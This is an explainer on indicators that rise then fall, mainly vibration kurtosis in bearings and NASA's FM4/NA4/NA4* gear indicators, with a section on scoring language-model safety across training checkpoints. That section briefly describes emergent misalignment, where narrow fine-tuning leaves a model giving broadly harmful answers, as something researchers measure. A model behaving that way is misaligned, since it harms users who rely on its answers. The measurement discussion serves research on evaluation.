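# Indicators That Rise and Then Fall: Single and Combined Measures of Machine Damage and of AI Safety During Training

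## What an indicator measures and how it can mislead

A non-monotonic indicator changes direction while the condition it tracks keeps moving the same way. It may rise when a machine begins to fail, peak, and then fall as the failure progresses, so that a late reading looks like an early one or even a healthy one. Engineers who monitor vibration have known about this problem for decades. Developers of language models may face it too when they track safety scores during training.

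The ball bearing is a standard example. A bearing sits inside a housing, and opening the housing means stopping the machine, so engineers attach a sensor to the outside, record the vibration and compute numbers from the record. One of these is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, which measures how spiky a signal is. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3, and a healthy bearing gives a value near that. When a small pit forms in the track that the balls run in, each ball that rolls over it gives a sharp knock, and kurtosis climbs. As the damage spreads, kurtosis drops. In *Acoustic Signal based Non-Contact Ball Bearing Fault Diagnosis Using Adaptive Wavelet Denoising* (2021), kurtosis rises clearly at an incipient fault, then decreases and stays fairly stable through the later fault period. According to *Non-negative tensor factorization-based dependence map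 analysis for local damage detection* (2025), kurtosis vanishes once the knocks come so often that they overlap. (That paper follows a common convention of subtracting 3 from kurtosis, so Gaussian noise has a value of zero.) A single reading at that stage would look normal even though the bearing is badly worn.

The mechanic's number is an indicator, a number that people compute from measurements and read as a sign of a system's condition. The mechanic wants to know the severity, which is how far the bearing has actually degraded. The baseline is the set of readings from the same bearing when it was new. The threshold is the value at which the mechanic decides to act, commonly three standard deviations above the healthy average.

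### One reading, two severities

Write x for the reading and s for the severity. Then

x = f(s) + noise

where f(s) is the average reading at severity s, and the noise covers everything else that moves the reading, such as changes in load or the chance content of a short recording. If f only ever rises, a higher reading means a worse bearing, and each reading points to one severity, give or take the noise. If f rises and then falls, that no longer holds.

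An invented curve makes the trouble easy to see. Let severity run from 0 (new) to 10 (about to fail), and let

f(s) = 3 + s(10 − s)/5.

The average reading starts at 3, peaks at 8 when s = 5, and is back at 3 when s = 10. A reading of 6.2 fits s = 2 and s = 8 equally well. Even a noiseless sensor could not tell them apart, because f gives both severities the same average reading. Near the peak, noise also makes severities hard to distinguish. The curve is so flat there that every severity from 4 to 6 gives an average reading within 0.2 of the maximum, and noise of that size hides the difference between them.

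With the threshold at 5, the average reading lies above it for every severity between about 1.1 and 8.9. A monitor that has run since the bearing was new will therefore catch the fault early, which makes the indicator quite good for detection. It is poor for grading the fault, because the alarm is the same at severity 2 and severity 8. Above 8.9 the alarm turns off, so someone who starts measuring only then will not detect the fault.

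Earlier readings can resolve some of this ambiguity. If the record goes back to the beginning and the damage cannot heal, a fall after a rise means the bearing is past the peak. But the readings have to be close enough together to show the peak. Suppose the mechanic inspects at s = 1, which gives 4.8, and next at s = 8, which gives 6.2. The record shows a gentle rise, so the mechanic would naturally conclude that severity has gone from 1 to 2, where the indicator also reads 6.2. A second indicator with a differently shaped curve can also help. If its values at s = 2 and s = 8 are clearly different, the two readings together show which severity is correct.

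Grading a fault also requires more knowledge than detecting one. To detect a fault, it is enough to know f(0) and the spread of the noise around it, which describe healthy readings, but grading requires the whole of f, which can't be learned from healthy machines.

### Condition monitoring

Condition monitoring means tracking measurements of a running machine to detect developing faults and judge how serious they are. It lets operators repair parts when their condition requires it, whereas a fixed schedule would have them replace many sound parts and still miss some failures. Matania, Bachar and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis*, count more than 100 monitored components on a Black Hawk helicopter, over 50 of them bearings. The procedure they describe isolates one component's vibration from that of its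 neighbours and resamples the signal by shaft angle instead of time. It then extracts features, which for gears may include kurtosis and the root mean square (RMS), the overall level of the vibration. These are combined with records from the healthy machine into a single number called a health indicator, which triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms, and operators choose where to set it using statistical tools or trial and error.

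Engineers in this field treat grading a fault's severity as a separate task. Dhungana (2025), in *Biomimicry as a decision-making methodology in condition monitoring*, lists four levels of development for such systems: detecting a fault, identifying its type, quantifying it, and forecasting its course. Matania and colleagues leave severity estimation out of their tutorial because its methods often require historical data on faults, which makes them less relevant to critical machines such as helicopters. Presumably few operators will run a helicopter gearbox until it fails just to record how an indicator changes as damage grows. Historical fault data would supply ground truth, an independent measurement of severity such as the size of a pit found when the bearing is opened.

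The tutorial also divides the life of a component into three phases: a healthy phase, one with a small fault that grows slowly, and one with a significant fault that grows fast. An engineer who mistakes severity 8 for severity 2 may well mistake the fast phase for the slow one and schedule the repair for a date after the bearing has failed.

### Three cases to keep apart

In the bearing example, the indicator falls while severity grows because f rises and then falls. Two other situations produce curves that people easily confuse with this one, and each calls for a different response.

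An indicator can also keep rising after the true quantity has begun to fall. A school that drills its pupils on past papers may raise their marks year after year, even though at some point the pupils begin to learn less of the subject. Practice at the exam format is raising the marks, so they no longer track knowledge as they did at the start. Nobody can detect this from the marks alone, because their curve shows no suspicious bend.

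Sometimes an indicator falls because the system has recovered. When someone replaces a damaged bearing, severity returns to zero and kurtosis returns to 3, so the indicator has worked properly throughout.

On a plot of the indicator alone, a hidden worsening and a real recovery can look exactly the same. Steel does not heal, so if the maintenance log records no repair and a bearing's load and speed have stayed the same, a falling kurtosis is not a sign of recovery. In a language model, however, later training can reverse a change in behaviour that earlier training caused, so a safety score that worsens and then improves may or may not reflect a real improvement. Telling which requires evidence from outside the indicator, and the kinds of evidence available depend on how these models are trained and scored.

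### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

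Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, each a prompt with a good answer. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, and their customers use it afterwards to adapt the model to a task of their own. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has preferred. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the training lowers the loss

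−log σ( β [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] ).

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It can therefore be a misleading indicator, because it can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer loses probability faster.

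In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a separately trained reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is then both the target of training and a measure of its progress, like the school's exam marks.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%.

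A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and scoring a series of checkpoints gives a curve of safety over training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings each. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the training data, and they scored the model at every epoch. Each of the 80 runs therefore yields a curve of five points, with the unmodified model as the baseline. This is a short record by the standards of vibration monitoring, and a peak between two checkpoints would not appear in it.

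### How researchers score its safety

The usual safety indicator is the harmfulness rate, which is the share of a model's responses to a fixed set of unsafe requests that a judge (usually another model) marks as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled 1,840 such requests from four test collections and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. Severity here means how far the model's behaviour has changed across all the requests it might receive, which is less definite than a pit in steel. Any fixed set samples only some of those requests.

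A refusal score measures only whether the model declined. The same researchers scored refusals with the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. This judge was trained on 2,640 pairs of requests and responses that people had labelled. A response can be harmless without being a refusal, for example if it explains why a plan is dangerous and points to a source of help. A model that learns to write such responses will refuse less often with no loss of safety. Random errors by the judge add to the noise, while errors that grow or shrink as the model changes alter f itself.

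Coherence is whether a response is intelligible and relevant. A judge can score it directly, or researchers can approximate it with perplexity, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did using GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the scoring model gives to each token. A value of 20 means that, on average, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Higher values suggest less coherent text. Perplexity measures fluency more than relevance, since a fluent answer to a different question can have low perplexity.

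Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, for example on computer code with hidden security holes. Researchers look for it with open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what the model would do with great power. In a common procedure, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how well it accords with human interests, and again for coherence. Answers below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence count as misaligned. The coherence rule keeps gibberish out of this count, but the count can be divided by all answers or only by coherent ones, and the choice can reverse a trend. Suppose that 20 out of 100 answers are misaligned and all 100 are coherent. After more training, 50 answers are gibberish and 15 of the 50 coherent answers are misaligned. Misalignment has fallen from 20% to 15% of all answers but risen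 from 20% to 30% of coherent answers.

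## Why the kurtosis of a damaged bearing rises and then falls

Kurtosis depends on how unevenly a signal's energy is spread over time, not on its total energy. A bearing with damage all around its track produces a strong signal nearly all the time, and a steady strong signal can have the same kurtosis as a steady weak one. The late fall in kurtosis therefore comes from the statistic itself, and a better sensor would not remove it.

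### How spreading damage changes the vibration

Even a finely ground bearing surface has microscopic peaks. Martin estimates in *Detection of Bearing Failure in Machines* that two such surfaces touch over only about 0.1% of their nominal contact area. As the bearing turns, the peaks continually weld together and break off. The peak heights on an undamaged surface follow a Gaussian distribution, and the vibration they cause is also roughly Gaussian after the machine's regular tones are filtered out. According to Martin, removing everything below 2.5 kHz is usually enough.

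A pit adds short bursts of vibration. Each passing ball causes a brief knock that sets the bearing and its housing ringing at their natural frequencies. Damping makes the ringing die away, often before the next ball arrives. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (2022) gives a rate of 236.4 blows a second, or one every 4.2 milliseconds, for an outer-ring defect in a bearing from a widely used run-to-failure experiment at the University of Cincinnati. If the ringing from each blow lasted 0.2 milliseconds (an invented figure), the signal would be loud about 5% of the time. With twenty such pits at random places around the track, at least one would be ringing about 60% of the time.

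Overlap also changes the shape of the signal. When many independent contributions of similar size add up, their sum approaches a Gaussian, whatever the shape of each one. For n identical independent signals, the amount by which kurtosis exceeds 3 shrinks by a factor of n. If a single pit alone produced a kurtosis of 23, ten pits would produce 5 and a hundred would produce 3.2. Real pits are not fully independent, since the same balls strike all of them, but the tendency is the same. *Non-Stationary Vibratory Signatures Bearing Fault Detection Using Alternative Novel Kurtosis-based Statistical Analysis* (Kasim, Mohamed and Nuawi, 2022) describes the effect on the frequency spectrum. As a defect becomes widespread, the bearing vibrates more randomly and its parts fit more loosely, and a raised noise floor, which engineers call a haystack, replaces the distinct peaks of an early defect.

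### RMS, crest factor and kurtosis

All three indicators come from the same list of N samples x₁, …, x_N, taken from the sensor at equal intervals. With x̄ as their mean,

RMS = √[ (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

crest factor = (largest |xᵢ − x̄|) / RMS

kurtosis K = [ (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ ] / RMS⁴

RMS has the units of the measurement, usually acceleration in multiples of g. Crest factor and kurtosis have no units, so if every sample doubles, RMS doubles and they stay the same. The fourth power in kurtosis gives rare large samples heavy weight. Crest factor depends on the single largest sample, so it varies more from one recording to the next.

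Because the loudness cancels, an engineer can interpret a kurtosis reading without having seen that machine before. Sound bearings give a kurtosis of about 3 and a crest factor of about 3.5 on quite different machines. RMS varies so widely between sound machines that one reading on its own says little. But the cancellation is also what brings kurtosis back down. Once damage has made the whole signal loud, RMS⁴ in the denominator has grown as much as the fourth moment in the numerator, and nothing in the ratio distinguishes the worn bearing from a new one. (Engineers who monitor gears later changed this denominator.)

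### A model of the peak

A mixture of two zero-mean Gaussian signals is enough to produce the rise and fall in kurtosis. A share p of the samples falls during knocks, and the rest fall in the quiet between them. The quiet samples have variance 1, and those during knocks have variance r > 1. As damage spreads, p grows from 0 to 1.

The variance of the whole signal is the weighted average of the two variances:

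(1 − p) + pr = 1 + p(r − 1).

A Gaussian with zero mean and variance v has a fourth moment of 3v², so the fourth moment of the whole signal is

3(1 − p) + 3pr² = 3[1 + p(r² − 1)].

Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the variance gives

K = 3(1 + p(r² − 1)) / (1 + p(r − 1))².

When p = 0 this equals 3, and when p = 1 it is 3r²/r², which is also 3. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

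(r² − 1)(1 + p(r − 1)) = 2(r − 1)(1 + p(r² − 1)).

This simplifies to p = 1/(r + 1), and putting that value back into the formula gives a peak height of 3(r + 1)²/(4r).

Kurtosis peaks when the knocks carry exactly half of the vibration energy. At the peak, p = 1/(r + 1), so the quiet samples contribute 1 − p = r/(r + 1) to the variance, and the loud samples contribute pr, which is also r/(r + 1). The total variance is 2r/(r + 1), which is always less than 2, so RMS has risen by a factor of less than √2 (about 41%), however violent the knocks are. In this model, a bearing whose RMS has risen by more than that is already past its kurtosis peak.

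The table below shows the model's results for r = 100, where the knocks are ten times as loud as the background. The largest sample depends on the length of the recording, so the crest factors given are typical values for 20,000 samples.

| Share of loud samples, p | Kurtosis | Crest factor | RMS relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 21 | 1.4 |
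| 0.1 | 25 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Kurtosis is nearly the same at p = 0.001 and p = 0.1, although knocks fill a hundred times as much of the signal at p = 0.1. RMS separates the two cases easily, but kurtosis is more sensitive to early damage. When one sample in a thousand is loud, kurtosis has risen from 3 to 27, while RMS has risen by 5%, a change that a small difference in load could hide. Crest factor, the peak divided by the RMS, rises and falls for a related reason. After the first few hundred loud samples, further ones seldom exceed the existing peak by much, but they all add to the RMS, so the crest factor falls.

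### What the model leaves out

In the model, knocks become more common (p rises) but not harder (r stays fixed). A real pit grows wider and deeper, so r may rise along with p. If p goes from 0.01 to 0.02 while r goes from 20 to 200, kurtosis climbs from about 11 to about 97, even though p = 0.02 is beyond the peak for r = 200. Kurtosis can therefore start to fall much later than in the table, or not fall at all before the bearing fails. The model also gives all the loud samples the same variance, although the ringing after a real knock fades. The regular timing of the knocks doesn't matter, because kurtosis does not depend on the order of the samples.

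The rest of the machine matters more. A sine wave has a kurtosis of 1.5, so steady tones from shafts and gears pull the reading down, and Martin treats values under 3 as a sign of such contamination. Strong tones can also hide a defect altogether. Engineers who put a defect into the inner race (the inner of the bearing's two tracks) on a gear test rig recorded the vibration up to 40 kHz and compared it with that of a new bearing:

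| Frequency band | Kurtosis, new | Kurtosis, damaged | RMS, new (g) | RMS, damaged (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 kHz | 3.75 | 4.57 | 5.49 | 5.40 |
| 0–10 kHz | 3.76 | 3.64 | 5.39 | 4.87 |
| 10–20 kHz | 3.27 | 7.42 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 20–40 kHz | 3.48 | 25.36 | 0.48 | 1.69 |

Over the full frequency range, RMS is slightly lower with the damaged bearing than with the new one, and kurtosis is only moderately higher, because the gears mask the bearing below 10 kHz. Between 20 and 40 kHz, where the ringing of the structure dominates, kurtosis is above 25 and RMS is 3.5 times the value for the new bearing. These values are close to the row for p = 0.1 in the model's table, so even a single implanted defect may lie past the peak in a band where its ringing lasts long enough. The agreement shows that the model's numbers are realistic, though one pair of recordings can't confirm the model.

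### What tests on damaged bearings found

D. Dyer and R. M. Stewart proposed kurtosis for bearings in 1978, in *Detection of Rolling Element Bearing Damage by Statistical Vibration Analysis*. They compared the distribution of the vibration samples with the Gaussian curve of an undamaged bearing, both across the whole signal and within separate frequency bands. The method was practical because an inspector with a portable sensor would not need the machine's history. Martin later added that such statistics are essentially unaffected by changes in load and speed.

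In tests that followed damage to later stages, kurtosis and crest factor returned to the levels of an undamaged bearing as the damage grew and the vibration became more random. Splitting the signal into frequency bands did not prevent this. In 1984 N. S. Swansson and S. C. Favaloro, working with a bearing test rig at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories, concluded that extensive damage calls for using several methods of analysis together.

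A test on that rig shows why a spectrum alone may not be enough either. Engineers overloaded a bearing, lubricated it poorly and took 24 vibration readings before the rig seized after 18 hours. They then found that the inner race had shed flakes of steel, the cage that spaces the balls had disintegrated, and heat had discoloured the balls and races. Yet below 5 kHz, multiples of the frequency at which each ball spins dominated the spectrum from the last minutes, and there was no strong sign of the frequency at which balls pass a defect in the inner race. The inner-race frequency did appear when the engineers used bicoherence, which measures whether different frequencies keep a fixed phase relation.

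More recent experiments mostly use artificial damage, so the experimenter knows its size. Cocconcelli, Curcurú and Rubini, in *Statistical evidence of central moments as fault indicators in ball bearing diagnostics*, used an electric pen to damage three bearings, one on the inner race, one on the outer race and one on a ball. They enlarged each defect in three steps, from a line about 1 mm wide to a square patch on the races, and from a small pit to a whole hemisphere on the ball. At each step they recorded one second of vibration at 1,602 revolutions per minute, cut it into 27 single turns of the shaft, and used a rank test to compare the turns with those of a healthy bearing.

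Kurtosis differed significantly from the healthy value at all three levels of inner-race damage. On the outer race it detected the two larger defects but not the smallest (p-value 0.48). It did not detect the ball defect at any level, even when the damage covered half the ball. Variance, which is the square of RMS, detected all three levels of outer-race damage but not the smallest defect on the inner race. For the ball, variance differed significantly at the first and third levels but not at the second (p-value 0.99). Cocconcelli and colleagues note that none of these statistics always rose with damage. The 27 turns all come from the same second on the same bearing, so a small p-value shows only that two recordings differ. Another bearing with the same defect might well give a different result.

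Kasim and colleagues used public recordings from Case Western Reserve University to measure how well each indicator follows the size of an artificial defect. The defects were single points 0.175, 0.350 and 0.525 mm across, on the inner race or on a ball, and the motor ran at four loads. Averaged over the eight combinations of location and load, R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) was 0.89 for RMS and 0.41 for kurtosis. The kurtosis values varied widely, and for the inner race R² was 0.97 at a load of one horsepower but 0.06 at two and at three. An indicator that rises and then falls fits a straight line badly, so these results are consistent with some of the defects being past the peak. They don't establish it, because each fit has only a few defect sizes and all the defects are small. The difference between one horsepower and two is also hard to reconcile with the idea that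 kurtosis is insensitive to load.

The measures rank somewhat differently when bearings wear naturally. In 1991 Khan reported endurance tests in which bearings ran for between 100 and 900 hours before they failed, with damage to inner races, outer races and rolling elements. He computed RMS, peak level, crest factor and kurtosis throughout. Peak and RMS acceleration gave the most consistent trends, even for early damage, where kurtosis is supposed to have the advantage. Khan could compare each bearing with its own earlier readings, which removes the main objection to RMS. For advanced damage, he found the RMS of velocity and the ratio of RMS between 5 and 12.5 kHz to RMS below 5 kHz more useful. So the case for kurtosis is strongest when an inspector has only one recording of a bearing, but the inspector then can't tell whether kurtosis is still rising or already falling.

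### Plotting kurtosis against acceleration

Engineers can resolve much of this ambiguity by reading kurtosis and the level of vibration together. Martin describes a damage map that plots acceleration on the horizontal axis and kurtosis on the vertical axis. A healthy bearing sits at the lower left, with low values of both. In the mixture model with r = 100, the point first moves almost straight up, as kurtosis rises from 3 to 77 and RMS rises by 41%. It then moves right and down to the lower right, where kurtosis is 3 again and RMS is ten times the baseline. The two stages with almost equal kurtosis, at p = 0.001 and p = 0.1, are far apart on the map. In principle, the two readings together determine p and r.

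Martin filled in such a map with measurements in five frequency bands, from 2.5–5 kHz to 40–80 kHz. He ran a good bearing with lubricant, then cleaned it out and ran it dry, and plotted a point for each band in each state. He reports that laboratory tests made it possible to identify the type of damage in progress from the map, though he calls the locations of the different types tentative. He also gives kurtosis values of 2.9 for a good bearing, 3.8 for one with a hairline mark on the outer race, and 4.4 for one with severe scratches there. These values rise with the severity of the damage, so the three bearings alone give no reason to suspect that kurtosis ever falls.

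The horizontal axis still requires a baseline. A bearing that runs faster vibrates more strongly without being more damaged, which moves its point on the map to the right. A heavier load or a sensor mounted closer to the bearing has the same effect. Dividing each reading by one taken when the same bearing was healthy, at the same speed and load, removes most of these shifts. Without such records, a point at the lower right could mean a worn-out bearing or just a noisy machine.

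### When the overall level falls too

The map depends on acceleration continuing to rise, which does not always happen. In the Cincinnati experiment, described in *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026), four double-row roller bearings ran on one shaft at 2,000 revolutions per minute under a radial load of 6,000 pounds until at least one failed. In one test, from 12 to 19 February 2004, the outer race of a bearing failed. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* applied four measures of how concentrated a signal is, including a version of kurtosis calculated on the signal's frequencies, to a bearing that failed this way. All four helped to detect the fault early, but none moved in a single direction as the bearing degraded, and their curves fluctuated strongly.

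In the third of the three tests, the vibration amplitude of one bearing itself rose, fell and rose again. *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality* (2025) attributes the first rise to a crack or pit in the surface, the fall to continued rolling that smoothed the damaged area, and the second rise to the damage spreading over a larger area. RMS measures overall amplitude, so it presumably dipped too. The explanation is plausible, since a pit with rounded edges produces softer impacts, but the experimenters inspected the bearings only after the tests, so the smoothing is inferred from the curve.

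In the mixture model, smoothing lowers r and leaves p unchanged. If p is 0.1 and r drops from 100 to 25, the knocks have half the amplitude, kurtosis falls from 25 to about 16, and RMS falls from 3.3 times the baseline to 1.8. The point on the damage map moves back towards the healthy corner, although the steel that broke away is still missing. An engineer who looked only at the last few readings could easily mistake this for a recovery.

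A level trend can also mislead. In 1985, R. B. Randall described a growing pit whose vibration increased for four months and then stayed constant for another four, until the operators shut the machine down for repair. Had it kept running, fatigue beneath the surface would have continued and eventually broken away more metal. Vibration depends on how hard the balls strike the damaged area, and that force can stay constant or decrease as the damage grows. Engineers can also measure the metal particles that the bearing sheds into its lubricating oil, which provide evidence of damage that doesn't depend on the force of the impacts.

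## How gear monitoring redesigned an indicator that faded

Kurtosis returns to 3 on a badly worn bearing because its denominator grows along with the damage. The same problem occurs with gears, and in the 1990s engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center (later renamed Glenn) fixed the indicator by changing the denominator. The new indicator stays high for longer, but it also responds strongly to load.

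### FM4

As two gears turn, their teeth meet one pair after another and produce a strong tone at the mesh frequency, which is the number of teeth times the shaft speed. For a gear with 28 teeth at 10,000 revolutions per minute, this is about 4,667 Hz. A healthy gearbox also produces this tone, so an engineer has to remove it before looking for damage.

R. M. Stewart of the University of Southampton introduced FM4 for this purpose in 1977. The engineer resamples the vibration so that every revolution has the same number of points (1,024 in much of the NASA work) and averages many revolutions point by point. Vibration that is out of step with the shaft mostly cancels. The engineer then removes the shaft frequency, the mesh frequency, the multiples of both, and the first-order sidebands, which lie one shaft frequency on either side of the mesh tones. What remains is the difference signal d,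 and FM4 is its kurtosis:

FM4 = [ (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)⁴ ] / [ (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]²

An undamaged gear has an FM4 of about 3. One pitted tooth adds one burst per revolution, which raises FM4. As more teeth pit, FM4 falls for the same reason that kurtosis does on a bearing, and with all 28 teeth equally pitted it would be close to 3 again.

### NA4 and NA4*

James Zakrajsek and colleagues at NASA made two changes to FM4 and called the result NA4. They kept the first-order sidebands, which carry some of the evidence of damage, and called this fuller signal the residual signal, written e here. They also divided by a variance averaged over the whole run. If vⱼ is the variance of the residual signal in record j, and M is the latest record, then

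NA4 = [ (1/N) Σ (eᵢ − ē)⁴ ] / [ (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M ]²

where the numerator uses record M alone. The same number can be written as the kurtosis of the latest record multiplied by the square of its variance relative to the average. On a steady machine that second factor is 1. It grows when the gear vibrates more strongly than it has done so far, which is the information that kurtosis discards. But the records from the damaged gear also enter the average, so the denominator slowly catches up.

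Decker, Handschuh and Zakrajsek (1994), in *An Enhancement to the NA4 Gear Vibration Diagnostic Parameter*, stopped this by locking the denominator. Their version, NA4*, starts by collecting at least 30 records and taking the mean x̄ of their variances as the estimate for a healthy gearbox. For each new record it computes a limit

L = x̄ + Zσ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the earlier variances, n is their number, and Z is the value of the normal distribution for a chosen confidence level. If the new variance is within the limit, the record joins the healthy set and x̄ changes slightly. If it exceeds the limit, x̄ locks, and x̄² is the denominator for the rest of the run. Decker and colleagues tried nine confidence levels from 70% to 99% and suggested 80%, though they wanted more experience before settling on one.

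Dividing σ by √n puts the limit L very close to the mean. With 30 records and the one-sided 80% value of Z (0.84), L is only 0.15σ above x̄. If healthy variances scatter normally, more than 40% of them exceed L. The lock will therefore usually take effect within a few records of the thirtieth, whether or not the gear is damaged. NA4* then in effect compares the gear with its own first records, so those need to come from a sound gear under its normal load.

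### What the fixed denominator changes

In the mixture model of a damaged bearing, a share p of the samples is loud, with variance r, and the rest have variance 1. With the denominator fixed at the healthy value of 1, only the fourth moment is left:

3(1 + p(r² − 1))

This rises linearly as p grows from 0 to 1. The table uses r = 5, which gives a peak kurtosis of 5.4, equal to the highest FM4 value in one of the NASA tests.

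| Share of loud samples, p | Kurtosis | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.167 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 |

Kurtosis barely distinguishes p = 0.05 from p = 0.45, while the other reading differs by a factor of five.

NA4 with its running average lies between the two columns, and its position depends on time as well as damage. Suppose a gear gives 1,000 healthy records, then jumps to p = 1 and stays there. NA4 is about 40 after 100 more records, 8.3 after 1,000, and 3.5 after 10,000, even though the damage hasn't changed. A gear that wears out slowly can therefore look healthy on NA4, because the running average has had time to adapt.

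The fixed denominator guarantees a rise only while r does not shrink. If rolling smooths a pit, as it may have done in the third Cincinnati test, r shrinks and this reading falls too.

### The gear tests behind NA4*

Decker and colleagues compared the three indicators on four fatigue tests, in which the teeth pitted naturally. Three of the tests used pairs of 28-tooth spur gears (straight teeth, parallel shafts) at 10,000 revolutions per minute. The engineers ran each test until the readings looked bad enough to justify opening the rig.

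Decker and colleagues stopped the first spur test at 131 hours because NA4 was very high, and found two damaged teeth on the driving gear and two on the driven gear. They reinstalled the gears and ran them until roughly a third of the teeth on both had heavy pitting or spalling (the loss of larger flakes of metal). FM4 peaked at 5.4 and then dropped to about 3, its healthy value. NA4 and NA4* both rose to 25 and then fell to 15 as the damage progressed. NA4* stayed above NA4, but the two curves had nearly the same shape, so they concluded that the irregularities came from the numerator. An NA4* reading of 15 therefore indicated damage, but it could have come from either before or after the peak.

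The second test gave the clearest evidence for locking. By its end, four consecutive teeth on the driving gear and two on the driven gear were pitted, and NA4* continued to indicate damage while NA4 stopped responding to it. NA4* also did better in the third test, which left four damaged teeth on the driving gear after 74 hours, but the difference was smaller.

The fourth test used spiral bevel gears, which have curved teeth and connect shafts at an angle. It has the best record of severity because the engineers stopped the rig eight times to photograph the 12-tooth pinion, the smaller gear of the pair. Zakrajsek, Handschuh and Decker (1994), in *Application of Fault Detection Techniques to Spiral Bevel Gear Fatigue Data*, report that NA4 first rose at 1.25 hours, to between 4 and 6. At the first stop, after 5.5 hours, one tooth had a small pit. NA4 reached 7 when pitting covered half of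 that tooth and 17 when it covered more than three quarters. NA4 then fell as its averaged denominator grew, even though the damage was spreading. Neighbouring teeth began to pit at about 12 hours, three were mostly covered by 16 hours, and a third of one tooth had broken off by the end of the test, at just under 18 hours. NA4* remained sensitive. FM4 gave no coherent indication, even while the pitting was confined to one tooth, the kind of damage it was meant to detect.

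These results support the redesign, but the same group developed the indicator and ran all four tests. They also did not measure the damage continuously. In the first spur test, for example, they assumed from the curves themselves that much of it occurred at around 112 hours. Weak evidence of improvement is common in this field. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Performance of Gear Fault Detection Algorithms*, a later comparison of 88 gear analyses, states that developers proposed many such analyses over the decades without evidence that they detected faults significantly better than existing ones.

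### A comparison on 24 gear sets

A larger test came from an endurance study of spur pinions running against face gears, whose teeth are cut on the flat face of a disc. Lewicki, Dempsey and colleagues (2009), in *Gear Fault Detection Effectiveness as Applied to Tooth Surface Pitting Fatigue Damage*, recorded vibration once a minute from 24 sets. Seventeen sets failed by pitting, five on one or a few pinion teeth and twelve on many or all. The other seven wore without pitting. The researchers computed RMS, FM4 and NA4, but not NA4*.

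They labelled stretches of each record as healthy or faulty, fitted a normal distribution to each group, and chose a threshold that separated the two groups. The hit rate is the share of faulty readings above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy readings above it.

| Pinion damage | Indicator | Healthy mean | Faulty mean | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
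| One or a few teeth (5 sets) | RMS (g) | 3.39 | 4.97 | 4.24 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| | FM4 | 2.92 | 3.50 | 3.29 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| | NA4 | 3.47 | 38.46 | 7.14 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| Many teeth (9 sets) | RMS (g) | 4.64 | 6.67 | 6.14 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| | FM4 | 2.44 | 3.89 | 3.04 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| | NA4 | 2.76 | 28.45 | 5.52 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |

RMS did poorly because its healthy average ranged from 2.5 to 10.7 g between sets, so no single threshold suited them all. FM4 was steadier, but its faulty readings were close to its healthy ones, partly because it fell as the pitting spread. In one set it rose at the start of the failure, then declined while the failure continued. FM4's design suggests it should work better with few pitted teeth than with many, but its hit rate was higher with many. When Lewicki and colleagues rated the curves by eye, FM4 did better with few.

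The normal distribution fits NA4's faulty readings so badly that, even after the researchers capped readings at 50, the calculation gave a hit rate of 0.85 for the second group. They corrected it to 0.99. The false-alarm rate is probably understated. Over the healthy periods of all 24 sets, NA4 averaged 3.65 with a standard deviation of 1.91, so a threshold of 5.52 is only about one standard deviation above the mean. One set had a healthy average of 6.94, above that threshold, and was among three that the researchers left out of the calculation because they had difficulty classifying the faulty period.

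The task was also easier for NA4 here than in the spiral bevel test. A set counted as failed once a pit or spall reached a tenth of an inch, and testing stopped soon afterwards, so the running average presumably had little time to catch up.

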